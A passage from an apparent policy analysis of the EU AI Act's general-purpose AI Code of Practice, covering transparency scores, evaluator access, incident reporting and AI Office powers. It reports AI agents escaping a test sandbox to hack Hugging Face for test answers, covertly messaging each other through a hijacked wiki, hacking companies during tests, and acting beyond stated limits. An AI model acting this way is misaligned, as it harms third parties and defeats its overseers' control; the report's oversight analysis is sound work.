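| xAI | Safety chapter only | 16% | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | No | None published | D | F | F |
| Mistral AI | Yes | None published | Not graded | F | F |

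Signatories hold the top three places and the last. The top three also led the index in earlier editions, so their grades don't show that signing helped. Meta was the only company whose overall grade rose, while OpenAI and xAI fell. The Chinese developers did poorly, but Mistral did worse than any of them.

The Future of Life Institute does see some effect of regulation. It reports on its website that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, but that these sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear authority to make decisions. Meta's presence on this list suggests that the laws matter more than the Code, since Article 55 and California's law bind Meta regardless of the Code. It could also mean that Meta copied its competitors. The experts collected evidence only until 3 June 2026, two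 months before enforcement began, and also graded matters outside the Code, such as military use.

Stanford University's annual transparency index covers a different group of companies. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, such as whether a company discloses where its training data came from. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40. Part of the fall must come from changes to the index, because the 2025 edition introduced new indicators, made some old ones stricter and added four companies. Two of those four, xAI and Midjourney, tied for last place with 14 points.

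The differences between companies are therefore more informative than the average. On the project's website, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), Stanford CRFM reports that IBM scored 95, the highest result in three years, while Mistral lost 37 points and Meta lost 29. IBM and Mistral both signed the whole Code and Meta did not, so signing doesn't explain much here either. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* concludes that transparency depends mostly on how much each company chooses to prioritize it, and less on industry-wide incentives.

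The Code can increase documentation without increasing public knowledge. Amazon, Google, Mistral and OpenAI scored zero for basic information about their models, including size and architecture. All four signed the Transparency chapter, which commits them to recording the same facts in the Model Documentation Form. The AI Office can request the form at any time, but a researcher studying how a model's size affects its behavior still has to guess the size.

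### Summaries of training data

Article 53 requires every provider to publish a summary of its training content, following a template that the AI Office published in July 2025. The summary mainly serves people who want to enforce copyright or privacy rights, but alignment researchers could also use it, for example to check whether a company trained a model on the output of an older one. Such training could pass on the older model's unwanted behaviors.

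For *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched for these summaries in January 2026 and found only four. They added a similar Microsoft document without the official title and scored all five on up to 242 points, depending on which parts of the template applied. One person scored them and a second verified the scores. The transparency score reflects whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct, and the usefulness score reflects whether people can find and understand it.

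| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% | 97.1% |
| Bielik v3 | SpeakLeash | 88.0% | 71.1% |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% | 94.7% |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 82.5% | 86.0% |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% | 24.5% |

The four official summaries came from small companies and open projects. The search found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI, although several of them had released new models since the duty began in August 2025. Google and OpenAI had told Euractiv that they were still trying to understand the requirements. Small developers with far fewer lawyers had completed the same six-page template, so the delay probably had more to do with what the large companies would have to reveal, or with nobody being able to fine them until August 2026. The study can't show whether they published summaries once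 enforcement began.

Microsoft's document answers the template's question about data collected from the web by stating that the company "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". This comes close to pure compliance theater. However, Microsoft released Phi-4 in 2024, so no summary is due until August 2027, and the company may not have intended this document as one.

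Blankvoort and colleagues sent their findings to the four developers with official summaries. By the time they wrote their paper, only the team behind Apertus, the Swiss model, had replied. It confirmed the problems and promised to take them into account in its next summary. The problems were minor, but outsiders could find them only because the whole summary was public.

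## Access for independent evaluators

Researchers who can't read a company's full documents can still learn a lot by testing its models. Appendix 3.5 of the Code's safety chapter requires a Signatory to have independent external evaluators test a new model before release, with two exceptions. Measure 3.5 requires the Signatory to give some evaluators free access to the model after release.

According to interface's *Position Statement*, mandatory outside testing before release was arguably the most contested idea in the drafting. The statement defended it against growing opposition from industry.

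### Testing before release

The text in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires outside evaluation for each systemic risk, in addition to the company's own tests. A company that has outsiders test for help with weapons but not for loss of control has therefore done only part of the job. It can go without outside evaluators for a risk in two cases:

- The model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for that risk.
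- The company failed to appoint qualified evaluators, although it searched early (for example, through a public call open for 20 business days) and promptly notified the evaluators it identified. It must then consider the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

To qualify, an evaluator must have significant expertise in the risk, skill and experience in evaluating models, and appropriate information security. It must also agree to protect any commercially confidential information it needs to see.

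Muller and Teilhard De Chardin welcomed the requirement but warned of "potential loopholes". One might be a search for evaluators that the company expects to fail. The company could hold a four-week public call, offer five days of access to the public version of the model and demand a veto over publication. Good evaluators would probably decline. The company must justify the missing evaluation in its Model Report, so the AI Office could ask who applied and what terms they were offered.

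Outside evaluators must get adequate access, information, time and other resources, by the same standards as in-house teams. Where appropriate, this includes relevant training data and earlier test results. The Code's example of adequate time, 20 business days, matters most for detecting rare behavior. Suppose a model sabotages 1 in 500 tasks, and a team needs five days to set up its tests and can then run 100 tasks a day. The team has a 63 percent chance of seeing any sabotage with ten days of access and a 95 percent chance with 20.

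In the Model Report, the company must include any available reports from the outside evaluators, explain why it chose those evaluators, and describe whether and how their input affected the release. The evaluators keep control over publishing their findings. But the company has to include their reports only as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow, so a restrictive contract could keep an unwelcome report out. The company must also describe the access it gave the evaluators or have them describe it directly to the AI Office, which lets them report if they had too little time.

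### Free access after release

Under Measure 3.5, an "adequate number" of independent external evaluators get free access to:

- the most capable version on the market, with regard to the risk in question
- that version's chains of thought, if available
- the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards against that risk, such as a "helpful-only" model that lacks the usual training to refuse harmful requests, and its chains of thought if available

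The helpful-only version lets a researcher tell whether the model refused a task or couldn't do it, and the chains of thought may show whether the model recognized that it was being tested. The list doesn't mention the model's internal activations, which Appendix 3.5 covers, so researchers who study how models work internally may get less from this measure.

The company must publish suitable criteria for assessing applications, and it can set different criteria for each kind of access. It can provide access online, on its own premises, on hardware it supplies, or by releasing the model's parameters. The measure doesn't specify how many evaluators are enough, how quickly a company must answer an application, or how a rejected applicant can appeal.

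Companies can store and analyze these evaluators' results only to assess and reduce systemic risk. They can't train models on the inputs or outputs without the evaluators' express permission. Otherwise, a model might learn to pass a test without becoming safer. For testing before release, companies need that permission even to store or analyze the test runs.

Measure 3.5 also forbids "legal or technical retaliation" against evaluators for testing a model or publishing what they find. A lawsuit or a blocked account would presumably count. The protection applies as long as the evaluators:

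- don't intentionally disrupt the model's availability, unless the company expressly permits it
- don't intentionally access or use confidential user data in breach of EU law, and if they do access such data, collect only what they need, don't share it and delete it as soon as they legally can
- don't deliberately use their access to do anything that seriously endangers the public
- don't use their findings to threaten anyone (disclosure under policies and deadlines agreed in advance doesn't count as a threat)
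- follow the company's public procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities

That procedure must specify that the company can't delay or block publication for more than 30 business days after it learns of the findings. If a university group told a company on 7 September 2026 that its model hides mistakes from supervisors, the group could publish on 19 October, assuming no public holidays in between. A longer delay is allowed only when "exceptionally necessary", for instance if publication would materially increase the systemic risk. Companies could easily invoke this exception for a paper on how a model evades monitoring. A reasonable compromise would be to publish how often the model evades monitoring and withhold the method until the company has fixed the problem.

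The ban on retaliation has two weaknesses. It appears in the measure on access after release, but Appendix 3.5 has no equivalent, so evaluators who test a model before release may have to rely on their contracts for protection. It also doesn't clearly cover commercial retaliation, such as not hiring the evaluator again.

### Who tested the models of 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) includes METR's findings on whether Claude Mythos 5.1 could automate AI research, an example of what a developer can disclose about outside testing. Anthropic released the model to approved users on 1 September, alongside Fable 5.1, the same model with stronger safeguards.

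METR had online access to the model for 10 business days, half the period the Code gives as an example, and could see the model's reasoning. It ran only a few tests of its own and relied mainly on trends in earlier models and on information from Anthropic, which supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. Ten days may well be enough for so few tests, but METR had to trust Anthropic for much of its evidence.

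METR concluded that Mythos 5.1 was probably unable to reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. The model did very well in a contest based on training a small language model, but worse than experts on open-ended research and conceptual reasoning. Anthropic also published two criticisms from METR, which thought it plausible that the model's training had targeted tasks like the contest and suspected that Anthropic's staff had overestimated how much an earlier model sped up their work. METR added that it had not set out to verify Anthropic's claims about its own risk thresholds.

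Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) was not given access to Mythos 5.1 for testing before its release. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* relays a Financial Times report that this was the first time this had happened with a major model, and that comparable American organizations did get access. Anthropic had not publicly explained its decision. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that AISI had been allowed to test the earlier Mythos 5 and that Anthropic had paused some outside cyber evaluations. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 only in September, after months of talks, and still had no access to Mythos 5.1.

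AISI did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release that month. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* reports that AISI found the model sometimes took actions outside its task even when testers had spelled out the limits. These included simulated supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software it relies on. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data much less often than OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also describes tests by the security firm Gray Swan of whether instructions hidden in outside content can hijack the model.

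AISI sometimes publishes its own results, which is better for researchers than a passage in a developer's document. In April it reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete AISI's 32-step simulated network attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. A month later, Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer version had completed one of AISI's simulated networks in 6 of 10 attempts and another, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10.

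The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, helped Anthropic with one biology evaluation of Mythos 5. METR tested this model too. A summary on the website jc-aiwiki quotes METR's conclusion about automating research, which matches the September one almost word for word. The models may be similar, but researchers can't tell from a finding this broad what changed between them.

| Model and release month | Outside tester | Subject and known extent | Where results appeared |
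|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | AISI | Cyberattacks; 10 attempts at each simulated network | AISI's own reports |
| Claude Mythos 5, June | METR | Automating AI research | Anthropic's system card |
| Claude Mythos 5, June | Center for AI Safety | Contribution to one biology evaluation | Anthropic's system card |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September | METR | Automating AI research; 10 business days, with visible reasoning | Anthropic's system card |
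| GPT-6 Astra, September | AISI | Actions outside the assigned task | Summarized by Futurum Group |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | Apollo Research | Falsifying data | Summarized by Futurum Group |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | Gray Swan | Hijacking through hidden instructions | OpenAI's system card |

Signs of the free post-release access promised in Measure 3.5 are harder to find. OpenAI's public Framework has no criteria for selecting evaluators. In July 2026, OpenAI's help page *EU AI Act* listed contact routes for customers, copyright complaints and security incidents, but none for evaluators who want access. OpenAI may have published criteria elsewhere, but a university group couldn't learn how to apply from these two documents.

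Anthropic has a public policy for disclosing vulnerabilities and pays people who find certain flaws, including flaws in the classifiers that detect dangerous requests. These programs help test safeguards, but they don't entitle participants to a version of the model without those safeguards, so they can't replace the access in Measure 3.5.

### Can an evaluator be independent of the company that pays it?

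A developer that chooses and pays its own evaluator can pick a lenient one, and an evaluator that hopes to test the next model has a reason to be lenient. The Code requires evaluators to be free of the developer's financial control. A single fee probably doesn't give the developer that control, but providing most of an evaluator's income might.

The AI Office hadn't settled this question when companies were preparing their summer releases. In June, eleven months after the Code appeared, it was still using the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) to recruit experts for its workshop on evaluators' independence.

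Defenders of paid evaluators can reply that very few organizations have the necessary skills. METR has tested models for both OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote a sample Framework for developers, and is one of the Commission's contractors on loss of control. Excluding everyone who has worked with a developer would rule out some of the best evaluators. But METR's roles create another conflict of interest, because it could advise the AI Office on risk thresholds for companies whose models it also tests.

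The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, argues that outside assessors can offer independent methods and specialized expertise, but can't replace internal teams, which know their own systems best. This is a good reason to keep testing in-house and to give outside assessors more information, but it doesn't justify doing without them.

Contracts can solve part of the problem. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), one developer wrote that it had paid some private consultants, but that payment didn't depend on their findings. A good contract would also let evaluators publish after a fixed period and send their report to the AI Office. A developer will sometimes publish findings it might dislike, as Anthropic did when it included METR's critical comments in its system card.

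The dispute over Mythos 5.1 shows that a contract can't protect an evaluator the company never invites. AISI depends on developers to volunteer their models, though not on their fees. TNW reported that Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, told his followers that such an institute "has no teeth" and called for mandatory independent testing. The Code requires Signatories to get outside testing but lets them choose the tester, so Anthropic could leave out AISI and still comply if other qualified evaluators covered the same risks.

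Companies' selection of evaluators therefore seems a bigger problem than payment. The AI Office could partly address this by asking each company which qualified evaluators it turned down and why.

### How much of this access comes from the Code

Outside testing began before the Code. OpenAI has let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4, released in 2023. In a submission for the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, it cites Apollo's scheming tests and METR's autonomy tests of its 2024 model o1. The developer in the Future of Life Institute's survey had used METR, Apollo and Pattern Labs by July 2025.

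Some newer access comes from companies' own policies. Under its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to show some outside reviewers the passages it had removed from its public risk report on Mythos Preview and to ask them whether the redactions were appropriate.

The best evidence of the Code's influence is a passage in Anthropic's September system card. The company writes that it engages outside evaluators "as part of our Frontier Compliance Framework", and that their input contributes to its decisions on systemic risks and on whether to launch. The evaluators may test the model with its harmlessness training, without it, or both, which is close to what the Code calls for. The framework also covers California's law, so the passage doesn't prove that the Code led Anthropic to do this, though it does use the EU's term "systemic risk".

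The Code normally requires independent evaluators, but OpenAI's public Framework mentions them only among the experts the company "may" consult.

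## Serious incident reporting and the 2026 agent breaches

A well-tested model can still do things its testers didn't anticipate, so alignment researchers can learn a lot from what goes wrong after testing. Commitment 9 of the Code's safety chapter commits Signatories to tracking serious incidents and reporting them to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities. The first hard test of this commitment came in 2026, when agents built on OpenAI and Anthropic models broke into other organizations' systems.

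### What a report contains and when it is due

The official text from the European Commission (2025) lists nine things that a Signatory must report, as far as it knows them:

1. when the incident started and ended
2. the harm, and who suffered it
3. the chain of events that led to it
4. which model played a part
5. what material exists on the model's involvement
6. what the company has done or plans to do in response
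7. what it recommends that the authorities do
8. a root cause analysis, which covers the model's outputs, the inputs behind them, and any safeguards that failed or that somebody got around
9. patterns from the company's monitoring that may have a connection with the incident, such as data on near misses

The first seven belong in the initial report. The last two can come later, although they would interest alignment researchers most. The deadline for the initial report depends on the harm.

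| What the model's involvement led to | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and theft of a model's parameters (even by the model itself) | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

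The reporting period starts when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement, however long ago the incident happened. A reasonable suspicion of a causal link between the model and the incident is enough to require a report. Companies have twice as long to report a death as a hack, presumably because an attack may still be spreading.

Until the incident is resolved, the company sends an update at least every four weeks. A final report with all nine items is due within 60 days of resolution. An incident is resolved when the company has repaired the harm where possible and taken steps to assess and reduce the related systemic risk. The Code sets no deadline for resolving an incident, so a full root cause analysis could take a long time.

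Companies report near misses only when they seem connected to a serious incident. Suppose a company runs its agents on 100,000 internal tasks, and in 40 of them the agent tries to get around a block on internet access. It fails 39 times and succeeds once, breaking into another firm's server. The company has to report the break-in, and the report should cover the 39 failures as a pattern. If all 40 attempts had failed, the company would have had nothing to report, although it would have learned almost as much about the model's propensities. The AI Office might then hear of the attempts only if they led the company to update its Framework or Model Report.

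### The narrower definition in the AI Act

The Act's own definition of a serious incident, which the law firm DLA Piper (2025) quotes, covers an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four kinds of harm:

- a death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
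- serious harm to property or the environment

Cybersecurity breaches are not on this list. The Code sets a five-day deadline for reporting them, but under its glossary the Act's definitions prevail over any competing interpretation. A company could therefore argue that it has to report a breach only if the breach also caused one of the Act's four harms. The AI Office could reply that the Commission approved the Code with breaches included, and that a serious breach nearly always harms somebody's property. That reply seems convincing for an attack that shuts down a company's servers, but less so for one that only forces a company to change its passwords.

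Companies have little official guidance on when to report a serious incident involving a general-purpose model. The European Commission (2025) drafted guidance on serious incidents in September 2025, but it covers only high-risk AI systems and expressly excludes the reporting duty for general-purpose models. Two months later the Commission published a reporting template for those models, with fields that follow Commitment 9, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*.

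### The Hugging Face breach

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes a breach that occurred in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. The agents being tested ran on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful unreleased one. OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests and had confined the agents to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment without internet access. The agents escaped through a previously unknown software flaw and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, to get the answers to the test.

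The agents carried out tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The OECD incident monitor's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) reports that they stole no customer data.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible. OpenAI publicly acknowledged its part on 21 July, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

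If the breach counts as a serious incident, OpenAI had five days to report it from the date it became aware that its models were responsible, and that date isn't public. If OpenAI found out from the announcement on 16 July, the initial report was due by 21 July, the day OpenAI went public about the breach. If its engineers noticed the escape earlier, say on 12 July, the report was due by 17 July. The nine required items don't include the date the company found out, so an official who wants to check the deadline may have to ask for it.

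OpenAI did tell the AI Office about its breach. *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, a Reuters story by Foo, reports that Commission officials told reporters on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed them of their incidents before these became public. OpenAI's first notice must therefore have arrived by 21 July. Euractiv's September news report *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* also treats the breach as one that OpenAI reported to the AI Office. OpenAI met the deadline if it learned of its models' role on or after 16 July and if the early notice was more than a phone call and contained the seven required items.

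This account conflicts with a complaint from Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act. He said the EU had learned of the breach from a company blog post, and he urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively. His remarks appear in 高 (2026), *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese financial outlet Yicai. If the officials are right, the Commission didn't learn of the breach that way, but Parliament and the public probably did, because the Code doesn't require anybody to inform them.

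If OpenAI filed its initial report on 21 July and the incident remained unresolved, updates were due by 18 August, 15 September, 13 October and 10 November. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI sent them.

### Anthropic, a German wiki and RubyGems

Anthropic announced on 30 July that some of its Claude models had hacked into three companies during cybersecurity tests. Foo quotes officials who said that Anthropic had already briefed the Commission and that they expected more information from both companies. It isn't clear whether Anthropic also filed a formal report. Still, the disclosure supports the Code's defenders better than most of the record does, because Anthropic told both the regulator and the public about an embarrassing failure.

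Two other cases became public because outside researchers found them. In the spring, OpenAI agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and used it to pass messages to one another, making roughly 18,000 posts over two months. OpenAI confirmed this on 5 September and called it a case of misalignment. Reuters reported that OpenAI's leadership had known for weeks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

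News reports disagree on whether OpenAI reported the wiki case to the AI Office. The Next Web, again relying on Reuters, writes that Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report but wouldn't say when. Euractiv wrote on 18 September that OpenAI had not reported the case. Both mention the same Commission warning that incident reports are not just a box to tick, so they may have understood one briefing differently.

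If Reuters is right, OpenAI may have filed a report that it didn't owe. Hennis (2026) argues in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, a post for a compliance training firm, that the wiki case doesn't obviously meet the Act's definition, since nobody died, critical infrastructure kept running, and chatter on a dormant website falls well short of serious harm to property. Reporting it anyway would be a good sign, and the Code's assurance that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing might have helped. But this is weak evidence of candor, because the two outlets' accounts conflict and the filing is secret.

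The RubyGems case is clearer. RubyGems is an online registry where programmers download software packages. On 11 September, independent security researchers reported that OpenAI agents had targeted it in May and tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it couldn't confirm any attempt to exploit flaws. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had not filed a formal report.

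That may not have broken the rules. If OpenAI's description is accurate, nothing serious happened and no reporting deadline applied. If the researchers are right, the incident may have been a failed attack, which would be a near miss and not reportable on its own. OpenAI reported only the most serious of its known incidents, and Euractiv infers from this that it may interpret the reporting duty narrowly.

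| Incident | When it happened | Who made it public | What the AI Office received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | July 2026 | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Notice before OpenAI's announcement; a report, according to Euractiv |
| Three companies hacked by Claude models | During tests; made public on 30 July | Anthropic | Notice before the announcement; no confirmed formal report |
| German wiki | Spring 2026 | Outside researchers | A report, according to Reuters; none, according to Euractiv |
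| RubyGems | May 2026 | Outside researchers | No formal report |

Companies can only report incidents they notice, and the Code requires Signatories to review media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases for signs of serious incidents. They must also tell users and other companies how to report one. Hennis lists watching software repositories and public forums among the Code's examples of monitoring methods. The two cases involved a software registry and a wiki, the kinds of places this monitoring should cover, but outsiders exposed both. However, Signatories only have to "consider" these methods, and they could reasonably read them as a way to monitor their customers' use of a model rather than their own.

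### Does the duty cover models still in testing?

The Hugging Face breach happened inside OpenAI's own testing program, and Article 2(8) of the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, by the European think tank cep, argues that the breach therefore falls into a gap in the Act, because the reporting duty applies to providers of models on the market, while the affected model was unreleased and the evaluation was internal. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers quoted in the press make a similar argument.

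By contrast, Herbosch and Bastians (2026) argue in their Lawfare article *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI had to report the breach, but they warn that companies may not have to report future incidents.

That conclusion is easiest to reach for GPT-5.6 Sol. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small technology firms, points out that Sol was already a released product, available in Europe, whose provider had a duty to report serious incidents. The Code's glossary strengthens the argument because it generally counts versions with few or no safeguards as part of the same model, so switching off the classifiers for a test didn't make Sol a different model. The glossary also defines "use" of a model to include use by the Signatory itself.

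According to The Next Web, OpenAI said that the model chiefly responsible was an internal research model that it never released. OpenAI could cite this in its defense, but the Code's deadlines apply if a Signatory's model led to the harm "directly or indirectly", so a supporting role by Sol could be enough. How much Sol contributed remains unclear.

If no released model was involved, the case for a duty to report is harder to make and depends on two passages. The first is Article 2(8), whose exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, reports that it is unclear how this applies when a model escapes from a supposedly contained test. A test that reaches another company's servers could count as real-world testing, or the phrase could cover only planned trials, which would leave out an unplanned escape.

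The second is Recital 115 of the Act, which describes a duty to report when "the development or use of the model" causes a serious incident (ai-act-law.eu, *Recital 115 Mandatory reporting of risk events*). Commitment 9 likewise covers the entire model lifecycle, which includes development before a model goes on the market, according to the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Code. However, a recital can only help interpret a law's articles, not override them. The Code can't extend the Act either, although a Signatory that ignores its own commitment will have to explain why.

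| Where the incident happens | Is there a duty to report, if the harm is serious enough? |
|---|---|
| A released model, in a customer's hands | Yes |
| A released model, in the company's own tests | Probably, though companies can cite the testing exemption |
| A model in testing that later goes on the market | Disputed: Recital 115 mentions development, but Article 2(8) exempts testing |
| A model that the company only uses internally and never releases | Doubtful, because the duty applies to models on the market |

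The reporting duty is therefore weakest where researchers most need information. Arnold and Llerena expect companies' internal models to usually be more capable than their public ones, and often to run with fewer safeguards. They find a similar gap in the United States, where laws including California's arguably didn't require a report on the Hugging Face incident.

The Commission may avoid the problem by relying on a different duty. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites people familiar with the Commission's plans who say the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Article 55 requires companies to assess risks from a model's development, but a penalty for poor risk assessment wouldn't establish that companies must report future escapes.

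### What researchers received

After the Hugging Face breach, Arnold and Llerena listed what outsiders needed to know, drawing partly on questions from Stephen Casper. How hard was the sandbox to escape? Did the instructions put the agents under strong pressure to succeed? How did the models differ from the public versions? How did OpenAI detect the breach, how long did this take, and had it seen anything similar?

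A full report under Commitment 9 should answer several of these questions, so the AI Office may already have a document that would settle much of the debate about what the breach means for alignment. The Act's confidentiality rules apply to the report, and the Code doesn't require anyone to publish even a summary.

As of December 2026, the AI Office does not seem to have released a public database of serious incidents, a count of the reports it has received or a summary of their findings. Uuk reports that on 16 November the Office gave a presentation on technological developments that covered incidents to the AI Act's Advisory Forum, a group of outside stakeholders. The Commission may not have a complete count, since in November it was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened.

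Publishing more wouldn't have to expose trade secrets. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies anonymize and combine reports. Similarly, American pilots have for decades sent accounts of near misses to NASA, which removes identifying details and publishes them in a searchable database. Anonymity would be harder to protect with only a handful of frontier developers. But even a yearly table of incidents by type of harm, failed safeguard and time to detection would give researchers data to analyze.

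AI regulators have few incident reporting systems in their own field to learn from. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that by July 2025 only the EU and China had adopted mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI. It also found no earlier comprehensive analysis of which reporting system designs suit which purposes.

Two public databases cover the Hugging Face breach, but neither draws on reports to the AI Office. The OECD's monitor collects news stories automatically, and its summary of the breach is labeled "AI generated". The AI Incident Database, which is independent of governments, has an entry with twelve reports and a dated timeline. Both databases help people find cases, but they can contain little beyond what journalists, companies or outside researchers have already made public.

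Companies may learn more from one another. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI belong to the Frontier Model Forum, whose members have agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found it unclear how members use this agreement in practice. The agreement also doesn't give academics access to anything.

The companies' voluntary disclosures were the most useful to researchers. Euractiv reported that on 16 September OpenAI published further cases of what it called misalignment and announced an internal framework for reporting incidents faster. By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026).

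| | Reports under Commitment 9 | OpenAI's published cases |
|---|---|---|
| What qualifies | Serious harm | Misbehavior, even without serious harm |
| Who decides what goes in | The company, subject to the AI Office's questions | The company |
| Root cause analysis | Required by the final report | Optional |
| Deadline | 2 to 15 days for the initial report | None in law |
| Who can read it | The AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | Anyone |

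The lower threshold matters a great deal for alignment research because an agent that quietly exceeds its instructions without doing damage may reveal more about its propensities than an expensive accident does. Anyone can also use the published cases to build tests.

But researchers can't tell from 19 cases how often agents misbehave. The true number might be close to 19 if OpenAI examined all of its agents' work, but it would be around 1,900 if OpenAI found these cases by closely examining a random 1 percent. To estimate the rate, researchers would need to know how many tasks the agents ran, how many of these OpenAI checked, and how it chose which cases to publish. OpenAI also published many of the cases months after they happened.

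In July, Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, urged OpenAI to release the details of the hack so that others could study them, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack*. Some of the later detail came from outsiders. The AI Incident Database records that on 25 September researchers at Parse published a technical reconstruction of the agents' activity, and that OpenAI called their findings consistent with activity it was already investigating.

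The Code probably deserves only a little credit for the 19 cases. In November 2025, three months after the duty to report took effect, the Future of Life Institute found no information on any OpenAI framework for reporting serious incidents. OpenAI promised a framework in September 2026, when it confirmed the wiki case that outside researchers had found. Exposure therefore looks like the main cause, though the Commission had gained the power to impose fines a month earlier, and its spokesperson was publicly warning companies to take incident reports seriously.

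## Whether the AI Office can check what it is told

Outside researchers, not officials, uncovered the wiki and RubyGems cases, so the AI Office can't assume that companies tell it everything that matters. Model Reports have the same problem. Suppose one company spends €3 million testing a model for sabotage and reports an awkward result, with six pages on what the test might have missed. A competitor spends €100,000 on a weak test, finds nothing, and hires a good writer to prepare its report. An official who can only read the reports may well prefer the competitor's. If this happens a few times, both companies have a reason to spend less on tests and more on writing. An official who can rerun the tests would notice the difference, so much of the dispute over the Code depends on whether the AI Office can check what companies report.

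### What the law allows

The AI Act gives the Commission a series of escalating powers, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) sets out the four relevant articles.

| Power | What the Commission can do | Known use by 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information (Article 91) | Demand documents and answers | Requests in August and October |
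| Evaluation (Article 92) | Test a model, or have independent experts test it, and require access | None |
| Corrective measures (Article 93) | Order a company to comply or reduce a risk; restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None |
| Fine (Article 101) | Charge up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |

If a company ignores a request for information, the Commission can send another, and the company then risks a fine, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. False, incomplete or misleading answers can also lead to a fine, but this deters dishonesty only if someone could detect it.

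Evaluation is therefore the most important of these powers for science. Under the official text on the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the AI Office must consult the AI Board before evaluating a model. It can then proceed only if the information it requested is insufficient to judge whether the company complies, or if it wants to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Scientific Panel.

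The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, lets the Commission demand access to the model's parameters, its source code and the infrastructure it runs on. Testers can also inspect and change the system's state while they use the model, which would probably let them study its internal activations. Where necessary to protect the evaluation, the Commission can make the company switch off any logging that would trace the testers' activity. This also keeps the test questions out of training data.

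The Commission normally holds a structured dialogue with the company before ordering corrective measures. The company can offer commitments, which the Commission then makes binding. In urgent cases, the Commission can act before it opens formal proceedings, for example by keeping a model off the market based on a preliminary finding.

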